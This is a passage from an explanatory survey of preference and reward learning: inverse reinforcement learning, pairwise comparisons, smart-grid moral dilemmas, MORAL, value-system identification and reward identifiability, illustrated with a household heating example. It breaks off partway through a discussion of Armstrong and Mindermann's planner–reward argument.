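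A good average may not satisfy such preferences. *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a commuter who wants a minimum of both speed and comfort. A car that is fast for half the year and comfortable for the other half does well on average but never provides a satisfactory journey. The paper's agents therefore have to satisfy the user on each run separately.

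The method trains one neural network to serve a series of different utility functions. It divides the space of possible results into a grid and records the average utility in each cell. It then multiplies some of the network's weights by these averages, so a 0 switches a weight off and a 1 leaves it unchanged. Weights without a matching cell stay fully active for every user. Similar preferences therefore use similar parts of the network, and what the agent learns for one can help with the next.

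The occupant has two values, so dividing each into two steps gives four cells. If her utility is 1 when both scores are at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, the cells hold 0, 0, 0 and 1, which captures her preference exactly. If she raises both thresholds to 0.6, she is satisfied in only 64% of the last cell, so it holds 0.64, and the agent can no longer tell from the grid where her thresholds lie. A finer grid would help, but the number of cells grows quickly with the number of values. A layer with 4,096 weights has room for 64 steps per value with two values, eight with four, and four with six.

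Deschamps and colleagues tested the method on four standard problems, which did not include the smart grid. The agents trained on a series of utility functions, then tried to satisfy a larger set of them. The table gives their average utility on the larger set, where the maximum is 1.

| Test problem | Objectives | Without the method | With the method | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep sea treasure | 2 | 0.420 | 0.460 | Not reported |
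| Four room | 3 | 0.514 | 0.768 | 0.638 |
| Minecart | 3 | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.839 |
| Fruit tree | 6 | 0.269 | 0.270 | 0.380 |

The gain is large on the four-room problem, where an agent collects objects of three shapes. On the fruit-tree problem, all the agents settled on one solution for the first utility function and hardly changed it afterwards. Deschamps and colleagues think the rival method did better there because it happened to help exploration, not because it adapted better to new preferences. They generated the utility functions at random, using a grid much like the one in their method. This may have favoured their method, and people's real preferences may suit it less well.

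These agents are also given each utility function. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) says that the method adapts to changing non-linear preferences without a growing model, but that the current utility still has to come from outside. QSOM-MORL instead lets a person express a preference by choosing an action, without writing a formula. However, its stored actions don't supply the utility function that the newer agents need.

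LIRIS's *Thesis of Timon Deschamps*, a page from the team's laboratory, gives November 2026 as the estimated end of the doctorate and describes two further contributions. One reviews what makes an agent ethically aligned and uses a case study on a smart-grid simulator to show how hard this is to evaluate. The other concerns users who care about every single outcome and for whom a good outcome can't make up for a bad one. Some existing methods for such users need representations that grow exponentially with the number of objectives, but Deschamps found that representations that grow only with the square of that number often do as well or better. With ten steps per objective, for example, going from four objectives to eight would increase a full grid from 10,000 cells to 100 million, while a quadratic representation would become only about four times larger.

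## How the three methods compare

All three methods turn a person's choices into behaviour for an agent, but they divide the work differently between designers and users.

| | Inverse reinforcement learning | Pairwise comparisons | Smart-grid dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| What designers supply | A model or simulator of the environment, features, a choice model | Trajectories or responses to compare, a choice model | The list of moral values, a program that scores each one, training that finds the available actions |
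| What the person supplies | A record of behaviour | Judgements about which of two options is better | Thresholds, the bounds of each context, one action per context |
| What the method learns from the person | A reward function | A reward function | Which action to take in which context |
| What the agent does in a new situation | Maximises the learned reward | Maximises the learned reward | Repeats the stored action in a dilemma within a known context, and asks in any other dilemma |

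Inverse reinforcement learning and pairwise comparisons both infer a reward. A smart-grid agent instead receives its value scores and learns from its user only which action to take in each context.

Whether an agent infers weights or stores actions matters when the options change. Suppose the occupant has always chosen A, full heating, on cold evenings. One evening a fourth option, D, becomes available, scoring 0.85 on well-being and 0.4 on sustainability. An agent that had inferred weights of 0.7 for well-being and 0.3 for sustainability would score D at 0.715 and A at 0.69, so it would switch to D without asking. A smart-grid agent with thresholds of 0.6 and A stored for such evenings would keep choosing full heating, even though D offers twice the sustainability for slightly less well-being. However, wrong weights can mislead an agent in every situation, whereas a badly chosen stored action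 does harm only in the context it was stored for.

### What the stored choices could reveal

A user's answers to QSOM-MORL contain information about their value weights, though the method does not infer those weights. A user who picks one of k options turns down k − 1 others, which gives k − 1 comparisons. To use these comparisons, the program would have to store the rejected options and their scores along with the chosen action.

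If the user judges options by a weighted sum with weights w, each comparison implies

w · (scores of chosen option − scores of rejected option) ≥ 0

Every possible list of weights is a point in a space with one axis for each moral value. The weights that satisfy the inequality lie on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, in a region called a half-space. After several comparisons, the weights must lie where all the half-spaces overlap. If there are four values, and the weights are positive and add up to 1, the possible weights form a tetrahedron, and each new comparison can cut a piece off it.

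The household case needs only one number. Let w be the weight on well-being and 1 − w the weight on sustainability. The three options then score

A: 0.2 + 0.7w

B: 0.5 + 0.05w

C: 0.9 − 0.7w

If the occupant picks A, the comparison with C implies that w is at least 0.5. The comparison with B implies only that w is at least 0.46, so it adds nothing. Chaput answered 42 questions with about four options each, or roughly 126 comparisons. Even if many were redundant, they could narrow down four weights considerably, provided one set of weights explained all his answers.

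In practice, a program would replace these hard limits with the softmax choice rule, applied to the whole list of options at once. If three options have equal scores, the probability of picking each one is 1/3, but multiplying its probabilities of being chosen over each of the other two would give 1/4.

A user might also pick an action only because it uses no power from the national grid. A program given only the four value scores would attribute this choice to whichever values the action scored well on.

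### Someone who always picks B

Suppose the occupant chooses B, partial heating, every evening. B scores at least as high as A only if w is at most 0.46, and at least as high as C only if w is at least 0.53. No value of w satisfies both conditions, so the two half-spaces leave no possible weights.

Allowing for mistakes does not help much. For any w, the scores of A and C average 0.55, while B scores 0.5 + 0.05w, which is lower unless w is 1. Because the exponential function curves upwards, exp(β·score of A) and exp(β·score of C) average at least exp(0.55β), so their sum is more than twice exp(β·score of B). This holds even at w = 1, where B's score equals the average, because the scores of A and C then differ. The softmax rule therefore gives B a probability below one third for every w and every positive β. The highest probability it can give B is 0.31 at β = 5 and 0.23 at β = 20.

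At β = 0, each of the three options has a probability of one third, so the best fit is a person who chooses at random. Under that model, the probability of choosing B on all ten evenings is about 1 in 59,000. Yet the occupant is perfectly consistent, since the rule "maximise the worse score" explains all her choices. The worse score is 0.5 for B and 0.2 for both A and C.

The weighted sum causes this failure. A model that learned a separate reward for each option could give B a reward of 1 and the others 0. At β = 5, softmax would then predict B with a probability of 0.99. But the model would have no reward for a new option such as D. A designer could instead add the worse of an option's two scores as a third feature and let the program learn its weight, but the designer would have to think of that feature first. A neural network that took both scores as input could learn the rule without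 the added feature, though it would need choices among many more than three options.

The smart-grid system can handle this occupant because the agent either chooses B by itself or stores it after one question, depending on her thresholds. The system never has to express her preference as a formula, which is an advantage when nobody knows what the formula should be.

### Choices with unstated alternatives

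Treating an answer about a dilemma as a set of comparisons is one case of a more general idea. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that many kinds of human behaviour can serve as evidence about a reward in the same way. An observer has to specify what the person could have chosen and what each option means for the robot's behaviour. The second part is the grounding function ψ, which maps each option to a trajectory or a probability distribution over trajectories. The softmax rule then gives the probability of choosing option c from the set:

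P(c) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over all the options c′ in the set. When an option maps to several possible trajectories, their expected reward replaces r(ψ(c)).

In a pairwise comparison, the options are the two trajectories shown. In a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person could have produced. The method also covers behaviour that does not look like a choice between trajectories. If the occupant switches the heating off at nine when she could have done nothing, she shows that she prefers the same evening with no heating after nine to the one the agent had planned. The state of a room can also be evidence of what people prefer. If an unmarked carpet lies across the shortest path, people have probably taken care to walk around it.

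An answer in the smart-grid system also fits this description. The choice set contains the actions in the window, and each option represents taking that action. Jeon and colleagues mention a version of the rule that would suit this case because it uses actions and their Q-values instead of whole trajectories. A fuller version would also account for context, since the user is choosing what the agent should do across a range of situations.

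When nobody has written down the options a person had, an observer can easily get them wrong, and the same action can support opposite conclusions. Suppose an observer sees the occupant heat partly one evening. If her only alternative was full heating, w is at most 0.46, so she puts more weight on sustainability. If her only alternative was waiting, w is at least 0.53, so she puts more weight on well-being. Pairwise comparisons and smart-grid questions largely avoid this problem because the options shown are known.

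A shared choice model also lets an agent combine different kinds of evidence. If the choices are independent once the reward is known, the agent can multiply their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind of evidence. The household agent could then learn from the evenings when the occupant ran the heating herself, her answers to questions and the times she switched the heating off. Jeon and colleagues add that the kind of feedback people choose to give is also evidence. Someone who switches a robot off when she could have corrected its movement probably sees little worth keeping in what it was about to do.

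### Which question to ask

An agent that knows how informative each answer would be can choose its questions. Jeon and colleagues propose choosing the kind of feedback with the highest expected information gain, which measures how much an answer is likely to reduce uncertainty about the reward:

information gain = average of log[P(answer | reward) / P(answer)]

Here P(answer) is the probability of the answer averaged over all the rewards the agent considers possible. The gain is high if different rewards predict different answers, and zero if they all predict the same probabilities.

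Suppose the agent thinks the occupant's weight on well-being is either 0.7 or 0.3, with equal probability, and β is 5. Learning which is correct would give the agent one bit of information. Asking her to choose between A and C would give it 0.28 bits on average. Asking about A and B would give only 0.07, because her answer is fairly uncertain under both weights. Showing all three options would give 0.21, less than showing A and C alone, because she would pick B about a quarter of the time, and that choice is almost equally likely under both weights. A longer list allows more comparisons but isn't always more informative.

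In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were the best feedback early on, when the robot had little information, and comparisons became better later. One of their examples, in which a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it, helps to explain the early advantage. If two trajectories both reach the goal but only one crosses the rug, the person's choice shows what they think of the rug but nothing about the goal. A demonstration shows both, because the person could have gone somewhere else.

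*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) uses demonstrations first and comparisons second. It learns one reward function from each expert's demonstrations, then divides each reward by the return that a policy imitating that expert earns, so that rewards on a larger scale do not dominate the others. Designers can add their own reward for the main task.

In the second stage, the system learns how much weight to give each reward. It starts with a probability distribution over non-negative weights and trains an agent using the average weights. From time to time, it shows a person two of the agent's trajectories, asks which is better and updates the distribution using Bayes' theorem and the Bradley–Terry model. Training then continues with the new average. The person compares trajectories, as in ordinary preference-based learning, but the comparisons have to determine only a few weights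 instead of the parameters of a whole neural network.

To choose a pair, the system computes the average probability of each of the two possible answers and takes the smaller of the two, then asks about the pair where this number is highest. The maximum is 0.5, when the system cannot predict the answer at all. The rule is convenient, but two identical trajectories would also score 0.5, because every set of weights predicts an even chance. Scoring by information gain would correctly give such a pair zero. Peschl and colleagues draw pairs at random from the agent's recent behaviour, so exact duplicates should be rare in a complicated environment, but different trajectories with the same rewards could cause the same problem.

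They tested the system in two small simulated worlds. In the first, an agent on a six-by-six grid could fight a fire or escort six lost people to safety. The designers supplied a reward for fighting the fire, and 50 artificial demonstrations showed how to save people. A program answered the questions. It always chose the trajectory that saved more people and broke ties by time spent on the fire. After 25 answers, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 time steps fighting the fire. An agent trained by Christiano and colleagues' method with 1,000 answers saved 5.62 people but spent 12 steps on the fire.

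The difference between 25 and 1,000 answers exaggerates the advantage, because only the MORAL agent had the demonstrations and the designers' reward. The comparison does show that a few answers can be enough when a system already has its objectives and only has to balance them. The smart-grid agents start with a similar advantage, since they have a judge for every value.

In the second world, the agent delivered packages, helped people and cleaned tiles on a larger grid, where it could break vases by stepping on them. One set of demonstrations favoured helping and another favoured cleaning, but both avoided the vases. A program again answered the questions, choosing the trajectory whose mix of deliveries, help and cleaning was closer to a target ratio. Peschl and colleagues tried ratios made from the numbers 1 to 3 and found that most of the trained agents matched their targets closely.

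Choosing the questions carefully clearly improved the results. With the system's own selection rule, the agents came closer to the target ratios as the number of questions grew, but with random questions, 50 answers gave worse results than 25. Replacing 10% of the answers with random ones sharply increased the errors. Still, well-chosen questions with 30% random answers did slightly better than random questions with no mistakes. No real people took part, and their mistakes may be less random than the ones tested here.

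Peschl and colleagues also had the program prefer trajectories that broke more vases. The number of broken vases still fell during training, because both experts' rewards discouraged breaking them and the system could not give either reward a negative weight. This protects against a malicious user as long as all the demonstrations are safe, but it also means users can't teach the agent to care about something that none of the rewards includes.

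A smart-grid agent, by contrast, asks whenever no action meets its user's thresholds, however well it could predict her answer. If an agent is certain that the user's weight on well-being is 0.9, it would learn nothing by asking about A, B and C. An agent that asks only to reduce its uncertainty would therefore heat fully without consulting her, but the smart-grid agent would still ask if her thresholds were 0.6. If she lowered them to 0.2, the smart-grid agent would take A or C without asking, even if it could not predict which she preferred, whereas an agent that asks to reduce its uncertainty would have a good reason to ask about those two.

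Questions chosen to reduce uncertainty are more efficient for learning a person's weights. But Chaput and colleagues want people to settle difficult trade-offs themselves, and for that purpose a question can be worth asking even if the answer is predictable. A system could ask for both reasons, though this would interrupt its user more often.

### Learning the scores as well as the weights

MORAL learns a reward for each expert, and that reward may mix several values. The smart-grid system scores each value separately, but designers have to write the judges that produce these scores. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to learn the scores from people's comparisons and the weights on the values from their behaviour.

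One approach divides the problem of inferring values into two tasks. The first, value grounding, is to learn what each named value means in a particular setting. Experts compare pairs of trajectories on one value at a time, judging, for example, which of two routes is more sustainable, and a neural network learns a reward for that value from their comparisons. The second task, value system identification, is to infer how much weight a particular person or agent gives to each learned reward, by applying maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to their behavior.

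For the first task, experts have to say how much better one trajectory is as well as which is better. Suppose they say only that full heating beats waiting on well-being. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 would fit this judgement, but so would 9 and 2, and with the second pair a small weight on well-being would outweigh almost any concern for sustainability. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore train on a number between 0 and 1:

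y = exp(score of first) / (exp(score of first) + exp(score of second))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, but here y measures the strength of a preference, not the probability of an answer. With scores of 0.9 and 0.2, y is 0.67, and log(y / (1 − y)) gives back the difference of 0.7. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that, if the network fits all the y values exactly and a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories, the learned scores differ from the true ones only by a constant, which does not affect which trajectory is better.

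Few people could give such numbers directly. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that people could rate each trajectory on a scale, and a program would calculate y from the ratings. This is more practical, but it makes one point on the well-being scale count as much as one point on the sustainability scale before any weights are applied. The weights would then depend partly on how people use the two scales.

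The method makes three main assumptions about values and behaviour:

- A trajectory's score on a value is the sum of the rewards for its steps.
- An agent combines its values in a weighted sum and gives none of them a negative weight.
- Agents choose mainly according to their values, and consider anything else only to break ties.

It also assumes that everyone in the group means roughly the same thing by each value.

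Even under these assumptions, a person may choose the option that is worse on the value they weight most. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of a driver who counts efficiency twice as much as sustainability. A short route through the city scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway, so the driver takes the motorway, although it is less efficient. The weights also depend on the units of the scores, because each weight is how much one unit counts.

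The experiments tested the method in two simulated settings. In Firefighters, an agent fights a fire in a high-rise building and balances professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving as many lives as possible, whatever the consequences). In Roadworld, agents drive through part of Shanghai's road network and balance sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The experiments used 10,000 comparisons per value in Firefighters and 7,000 in Roadworld. For every set of weights tested, the learned scores correctly ranked more than 98% of new trajectory pairs in Firefighters and 100% in Roadworld.

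The second task gave more varied results. The table shows some of the agents. Their weights are listed in the order professionalism and proximity for Firefighters, and sustainability, comfort and efficiency for Roadworld.

| Setting | True weights | Learned weights | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.401, 0.601 | 99.3% |
| Roadworld | 1, 0, 0 | 0.941, 0.004, 0.055 | 99.0% |
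| Roadworld | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| Roadworld | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |

The last agent gave no weight to sustainability, but the method inferred a weight of 0.148. It still reproduced the agent's routes exactly, apart from ties, because fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together on these roads. The error does not matter for predicting routes, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether a driver cares about sustainability.

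These results mainly show that the method works when its assumptions are true. The simulated agents chose by weighted sums, as the method assumes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also fitted the weights to each agent's complete policy. With a real person, they would have only a sample of trajectories, so the estimates would be less certain. They acknowledge that they have not yet tested the method on real data on sequences of decisions.

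The occupant who always picks B would not fit their model, because no weighted sum explains her choices. They suggest that a neural network could combine the values in more complicated ways, but its output would be harder to interpret than a short list of weights. They also suggest letting the weights depend on context. A driver, for example, might put efficiency first on most roads and sustainability first in densely populated areas. The contexts that smart-grid users draw could be used for this, if each were given a set of weights instead of an action. This would help an occupant whose priorities change with the season, but not one who always picks B on the same kind of evening.

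### Choosing between whole policies

Another way to use a person's choice is as a lower limit on what the agent should achieve. Zeng (2025), in *Learning a Policy from User Preferences*, a master's thesis, proposes a method that trains several policies with different weights and shows the user the ones on the Pareto front. The user picks a favourite, and the next round of training continues only from policies that are about as good as the favourite, or better, on every objective. The lower limit for each objective is

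limit = z − δ · √|z|

where z is the favourite's score and δ sets how much slack to allow. If the occupant picked B and δ were 0.05, the limits would be 0.51 for well-being and 0.46 for sustainability. Both A and C would fall below one of them. The limits work like the smart-grid system's thresholds, except that the user sets them by pointing to a policy she likes and doesn't have to choose any numbers.

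Zeng compared this with the same training method without a user, in two standard simulations. In MountainCar, a car climbing out of a valley trades time against fuel. In HalfCheetah, a running robot trades speed against effort. A program played the user and always picked the policy closest to a target. The table shows how many of five runs reached the target within the time allowed.

| Simulation | Target | With user's choices | Without |
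|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | Balanced | 5 | 5 |
| MountainCar | Mostly time | 5 | 0 |
| MountainCar | Mostly fuel | 5 | 3 |
| HalfCheetah | Balanced | 3 | 5 |
| HalfCheetah | Mostly speed | 1 | 4 |
| HalfCheetah | Mostly low effort | 5 | 1 |

The user's choices helped with three of the four targets that favoured one objective, because the program no longer spent time on policies the user would never want. The choices did not help with the balanced targets. In MountainCar, the balanced target took 2.4 million training steps with the user's choices and 2.0 million without them.

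Zeng thinks the limits caused the failures in HalfCheetah by trapping the search. To reach a better policy, the search sometimes has to pass through policies that are worse on one objective, and the limits rule these out. The simulated user then picked the same policy round after round. A real user might have noticed that nothing was improving and picked a different one. Zeng suggests relaxing the limits automatically when progress stops.

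The method could still miss a compromise like B. The limits would allow B, but the program trains each policy to maximise a weighted sum, and B never has the highest weighted sum because it lies in a concave part of the Pareto front, below the straight line between A and C. Zeng tested the method only with simple targets and weighted-sum users, in simulations whose Pareto fronts were largely straight. Zeng leaves open whether a user's choices could guide the search to such compromises.

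## Why the same choices fit many different rewards

Methods that infer a reward function can fail even with unlimited data, because different rewards may predict exactly the same choices. A reward is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited supply of that data would leave only one candidate. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) takes several common kinds of data and, for each, sorts all possible rewards into groups whose members predict the same data. More data of the same kind can narrow the candidates to the right group, but not to a single reward within it.

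If all the rewards that fit a person's choices lead an agent to the same decisions, the agent can use any of them. But someone who wants to know what the person values needs the right one, or at least needs to know what all the candidates have in common. We first assume that the choice model is correct, so people choose exactly as the observer thinks they do.

### The zero reward

The simplest example is the zero reward, which makes every policy optimal. It satisfied Ng and Russell's condition for the occupant who always heats her house, and it would fit just as well if she never did.

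A more specific choice model excludes a reward of zero. Under the softmax rule, a person with that reward would choose at random, so an occupant who heats the house on 19 evenings out of 20 must have some other reward. An observer could instead assume that a person with several optimal actions sometimes takes each of them. But many other rewards remain possible under either assumption.

### Reward shaping

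Ng and colleagues described the most important family of such rewards in 1999. Let Φ, called a potential, be any function that gives a number to each state. Potential-based shaping replaces the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The reward here can depend on the next state s′ as well as the current state and the action. Each step adds an amount to the reward for the state it leads to and subtracts an amount for the state it leaves.

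Shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Along a trajectory that starts in s₀, the additional terms are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains, and γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. The return of every trajectory from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same.

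Softmax behaviour doesn't change either. Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in a state by Φ(s), and softmax depends only on the differences between Q-values. Kang gives a short proof that this also holds for the Q-values used in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

Suppose it is five o'clock, and the occupant can heat the house now or wait. Heating gives her an immediate reward of −0.3 and makes the house warm at six, which is worth 1 to her. Waiting gives her an immediate reward of 0 and leaves the house cold at six, which is worth 0. The example ends at six. With γ = 0.9, heating has a return of −0.3 + 0.9 = 0.6 and waiting has a return of 0, so she heats the house. Now let Φ be 1 for a warm house at six and 0 for every other state.

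| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Heating at five | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Waiting at five | 0 | 0 |
| Warm house at six | 1 | 0 |
| Cold house at six | 0 | 0 |

The returns are still 0.6 and 0, but under the shaped reward the occupant enjoys running the heating and doesn't care whether the house is warm.

The difference matters if she moves to a draughty house, where the heat escapes before six. Heating early would lose her 0.3 and achieve nothing, so she would wait. An agent with the shaped reward would still expect 0.6 from heating early and would do it every day. Rawat and Rust point out that a reward of this kind always exists. If the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, the model fits softmax behaviour perfectly, but we learn only that she likes doing what she does.

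The table causes this error by giving heating a single reward based on its usual result. With separate entries, the shaped reward would be 0.6 for heating that warms the house and −0.3 for heating that doesn't, and the agent would correctly wait in the draughty house. But heating always worked in the first house, so the occupant's behaviour there provides no evidence about the entry for heating that fails, and a program could fill it with any number.

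A similar problem arises when an action sometimes fails. Suppose heating works nine times out of ten. A reward of −0.3 in every case has the same average as a reward of 0.7 when heating works and −9.3 when it fails, so no record of her choices could distinguish them. In a house where heating works half the time, the averages would be −0.3 and −4.3. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on the next state, then for any action whose outcome probabilities have changed, and for any number, some reward fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that number as its average in the new environment.

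### What each kind of data fixes

The table summarises the main results of Skalse and colleagues for a single environment. These results assume unlimited data and, for softmax behaviour and noisy comparisons, a known β.

| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Softmax behaviour | Shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
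| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same Φ in every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Nothing, except rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of trajectory fragments | The overall scale, and sometimes the relative sizes of rewards |

For data on whole trajectories, the rewards for steps that nobody can ever reach also remain open.

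An observer can learn very little about rewards from optimal behaviour. If the occupant always heats at five, even an observer who knows that heating lowers her reward by 0.3 and that a cold house is worth 0 can conclude only that a warm house is worth at least a third. Values of 1 and 1,000 fit her choices equally well.

Softmax behaviour also reveals the size of the difference between the two Q-values. If β is 5 and she heats 95% of the time, the odds are about 20 to 1. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, and dividing by β gives a difference of 0.6. But she could produce this figure by liking heating, liking warmth, or any mixture of the two. Rawat and Rust explain that the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so a state with two actions provides only one independent number, while the observer needs two rewards. This leaves one number undetermined for each state, and a potential assigns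 one number to each state. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that, when rewards depend only on the state and action, shaping is the only remaining ambiguity.

Comparisons can reveal more about a person's rewards than her actions can, because they aren't limited to what she would do. If the occupant compares an hour of heating with an hour of doing nothing, and a warm hour with a cold one, her answers can separate the 0.3 she loses by heating from the 1 she gains from warmth. In the first house, comparing whole evenings would not separate them, because every evening that starts with heating also ends with a warm house.

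Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones. If someone who never makes a mistake ranks full heating above partial heating and partial heating above waiting, we still don't know whether partial heating is nearly as good as full heating or barely better than waiting. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so their error rates show how far apart the options are. An agent needs to know this to choose between guaranteed partial heating and a gamble that produces either full heating or none. Error-free comparisons may therefore not be enough to find the best policy, even in the environment they came from.

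The advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily on errors following the softmax rule exactly and on people answering the same question many times. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge both conditions. Real datasets usually contain only one or a few answers to each question, so the table's favourable row for fragments describes a limit that isn't reached in practice.

### Settling the rest

An observer can remove the remaining ambiguity by making assumptions about the reward. Economists often choose an anchor action in each state and set its reward to a known value, usually zero. Kang shows how this determines every other reward when β is 1. The choice probabilities give the differences between Q-values, and the anchor's known reward then gives an equation with only one solution for the value of each state. The observer can calculate the other rewards from these values.

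Kang calls the anchor a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". The heating example supports both views. Suppose the anchor sets the reward for doing nothing to zero in every state. At six, doing nothing is the occupant's only option, so a warm house and a cold house must both have a reward of zero. Heating at five then gets a reward of 0.6, which is the misleading reward in the table. That reward predicts her behaviour perfectly in the first house but fails in the draughty one.

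The assumption is safer when the anchor's value is obvious. Rawat and Rust describe research by Lee and colleagues on people who pay to read serial fiction one episode at a time. Lee and colleagues set the reward for abandoning a series to zero from that moment on, which is much more plausible than assuming that a cold evening is as good as a warm one.

Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. This rules out most shaping, since the shaping bonus usually varies with where an action leads. But a reward of this kind can't represent the cost of the action itself. In the heating example, the program would estimate the benefit of a warm house at 0.67 instead of 1, because it would have to attribute the whole difference of 0.6 to warmth an hour later. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning relies on the same assumption, because its function h is a learned potential.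 Kang shows that, even at its ideal end point, the training recovers only the logarithms of the person's choice probabilities, which don't separate the reward from h.

Observing the person somewhere else avoids some of these assumptions. With β = 5, the true reward and the shaped reward both give a 95% probability of heating in the first house. In the draughty house, the true reward gives 18% and the shaped one still gives 95%, so a few evenings of observation there would be enough to tell them apart. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if their transition probabilities differ enough. Observing her in a second well-insulated house would add nothing. Her reward must also stay the same in both houses, and it may not have if she moved because she had stopped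 caring about draughts.

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity more than either does alone if each rules out some rewards that the other allows. Within a single environment, however, most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities. An observer who has years of evenings from one house may therefore learn more from a week in a different house than from more evenings in the same one.

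Some predictions can be made without identifying a unique reward. If the cost of heating rises by 0.4 in the first house, the true reward gives heating a return of −0.7 + 0.9 = 0.2, and the shaped reward gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The returns are equal because the change affects the cost of an action but not its results. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues, among others, showing that some important predictions about policy changes are reliable even though the reward remains ambiguous.

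So far we have assumed that the observer knows the discount factor γ and the person's beliefs, but both can be as uncertain as the reward. Someone who values a warm house at 1 and has γ = 0.9 makes the same choice at five o'clock as someone who values it at 1.8 and has γ = 0.5. Rawat and Rust mention a proof by Yao and colleagues that observing people with different planning horizons can determine both the rewards and the discount factors.

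### Washing at night

Different values can also fit the same behaviour because they usually favour the same action. Suppose a household runs its washing machine at night, when electricity is cheaper and lower in carbon than in the early evening. On a sunny Sunday, solar power makes electricity at noon low in carbon, but the household still pays the higher daytime price. Electricity is cheap that night, but there is no wind, so gas and coal plants supply most of the power. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

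| Time of wash | Thrift | Ecology |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary early evening | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary night | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Sunny Sunday noon | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Windless Sunday night | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Let w be the household's weight on thrift and 1 − w its weight on ecology. On an ordinary day, washing at night is better by

0.6w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6

The weight w cancels out, so with β = 5 the household washes at night 95% of the time whether it cares only about money, only about carbon or about any mixture of the two. Even ten years of meter readings from ordinary days would not help us estimate w.

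If the two gaps differed slightly, the data would contain only a little information. With a gap of 0.6 for thrift and 0.5 for ecology, a household that cared only about money would wash at night 95% of the time, and one that cared only about carbon 92% of the time. An observer would need a few hundred washes to tell even these extremes apart, and would also have to know β precisely.

On the sunny Sunday, washing at night is better by

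0.6w − 0.6(1 − w) = 1.2w − 0.6

which is positive only if w is above 0.5. With β = 5, a household with a w of 0.8 waits for the night 86% of the time, and one with a w of 0.2 does so 14% of the time. If these were the only two possibilities and equally likely, one Sunday would provide 0.41 bits of information on average, compared with none on an ordinary day.

More trade-offs can narrow down the weight. Suppose noon keeps its advantage of 0.6 on ecology while the saving from washing at night varies. If the household switches from noon to night when the saving reaches 0.4, the two options must then be about equally good, so 0.4w = 0.6(1 − w) and w is 0.6. A household that switches at 0.2 has a w of 0.75.

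This is why questions about trade-offs are informative. An ordinary night wash beats an evening wash on both values, so choosing it reveals nothing about how a user weighs them. The smart-grid agents remove such dominated options before they ask a question, so users mostly see choices that can show how they weigh one value against another.

An observer whose list of values is incomplete can still misread the Sunday choice. The household may wash at night because everyone is out during the day, or because somebody finds the noise of the machine soothing, and either reason would look like thrift. The observer could check by putting the household on a flat tariff for a week, so that electricity costs the same at all hours. If the household still washed at night, even when electricity at noon was lower in carbon, neither thrift nor ecology could be the main reason.

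### A rational agent and its opposite

In all these examples, the observer knew how the person turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner accounts for all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the person's whole policy and has to work out which planner and reward produced it.

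Armstrong and Mindermann start from the fact that, for any reward function, some planner turns it into the observed policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function, and an agent that relied on it to serve the person could do very badly. They cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy the agent follows, there is some reward function under which its return falls short of the best possible by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

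When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. With a little extra code, that program can apply the planner to the reward and produce the policy too, so no pair that produces the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself.

Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum, since a short program can build each of them from the policy:

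- The planner always produces the observed policy, and the reward is zero. The person wants nothing.
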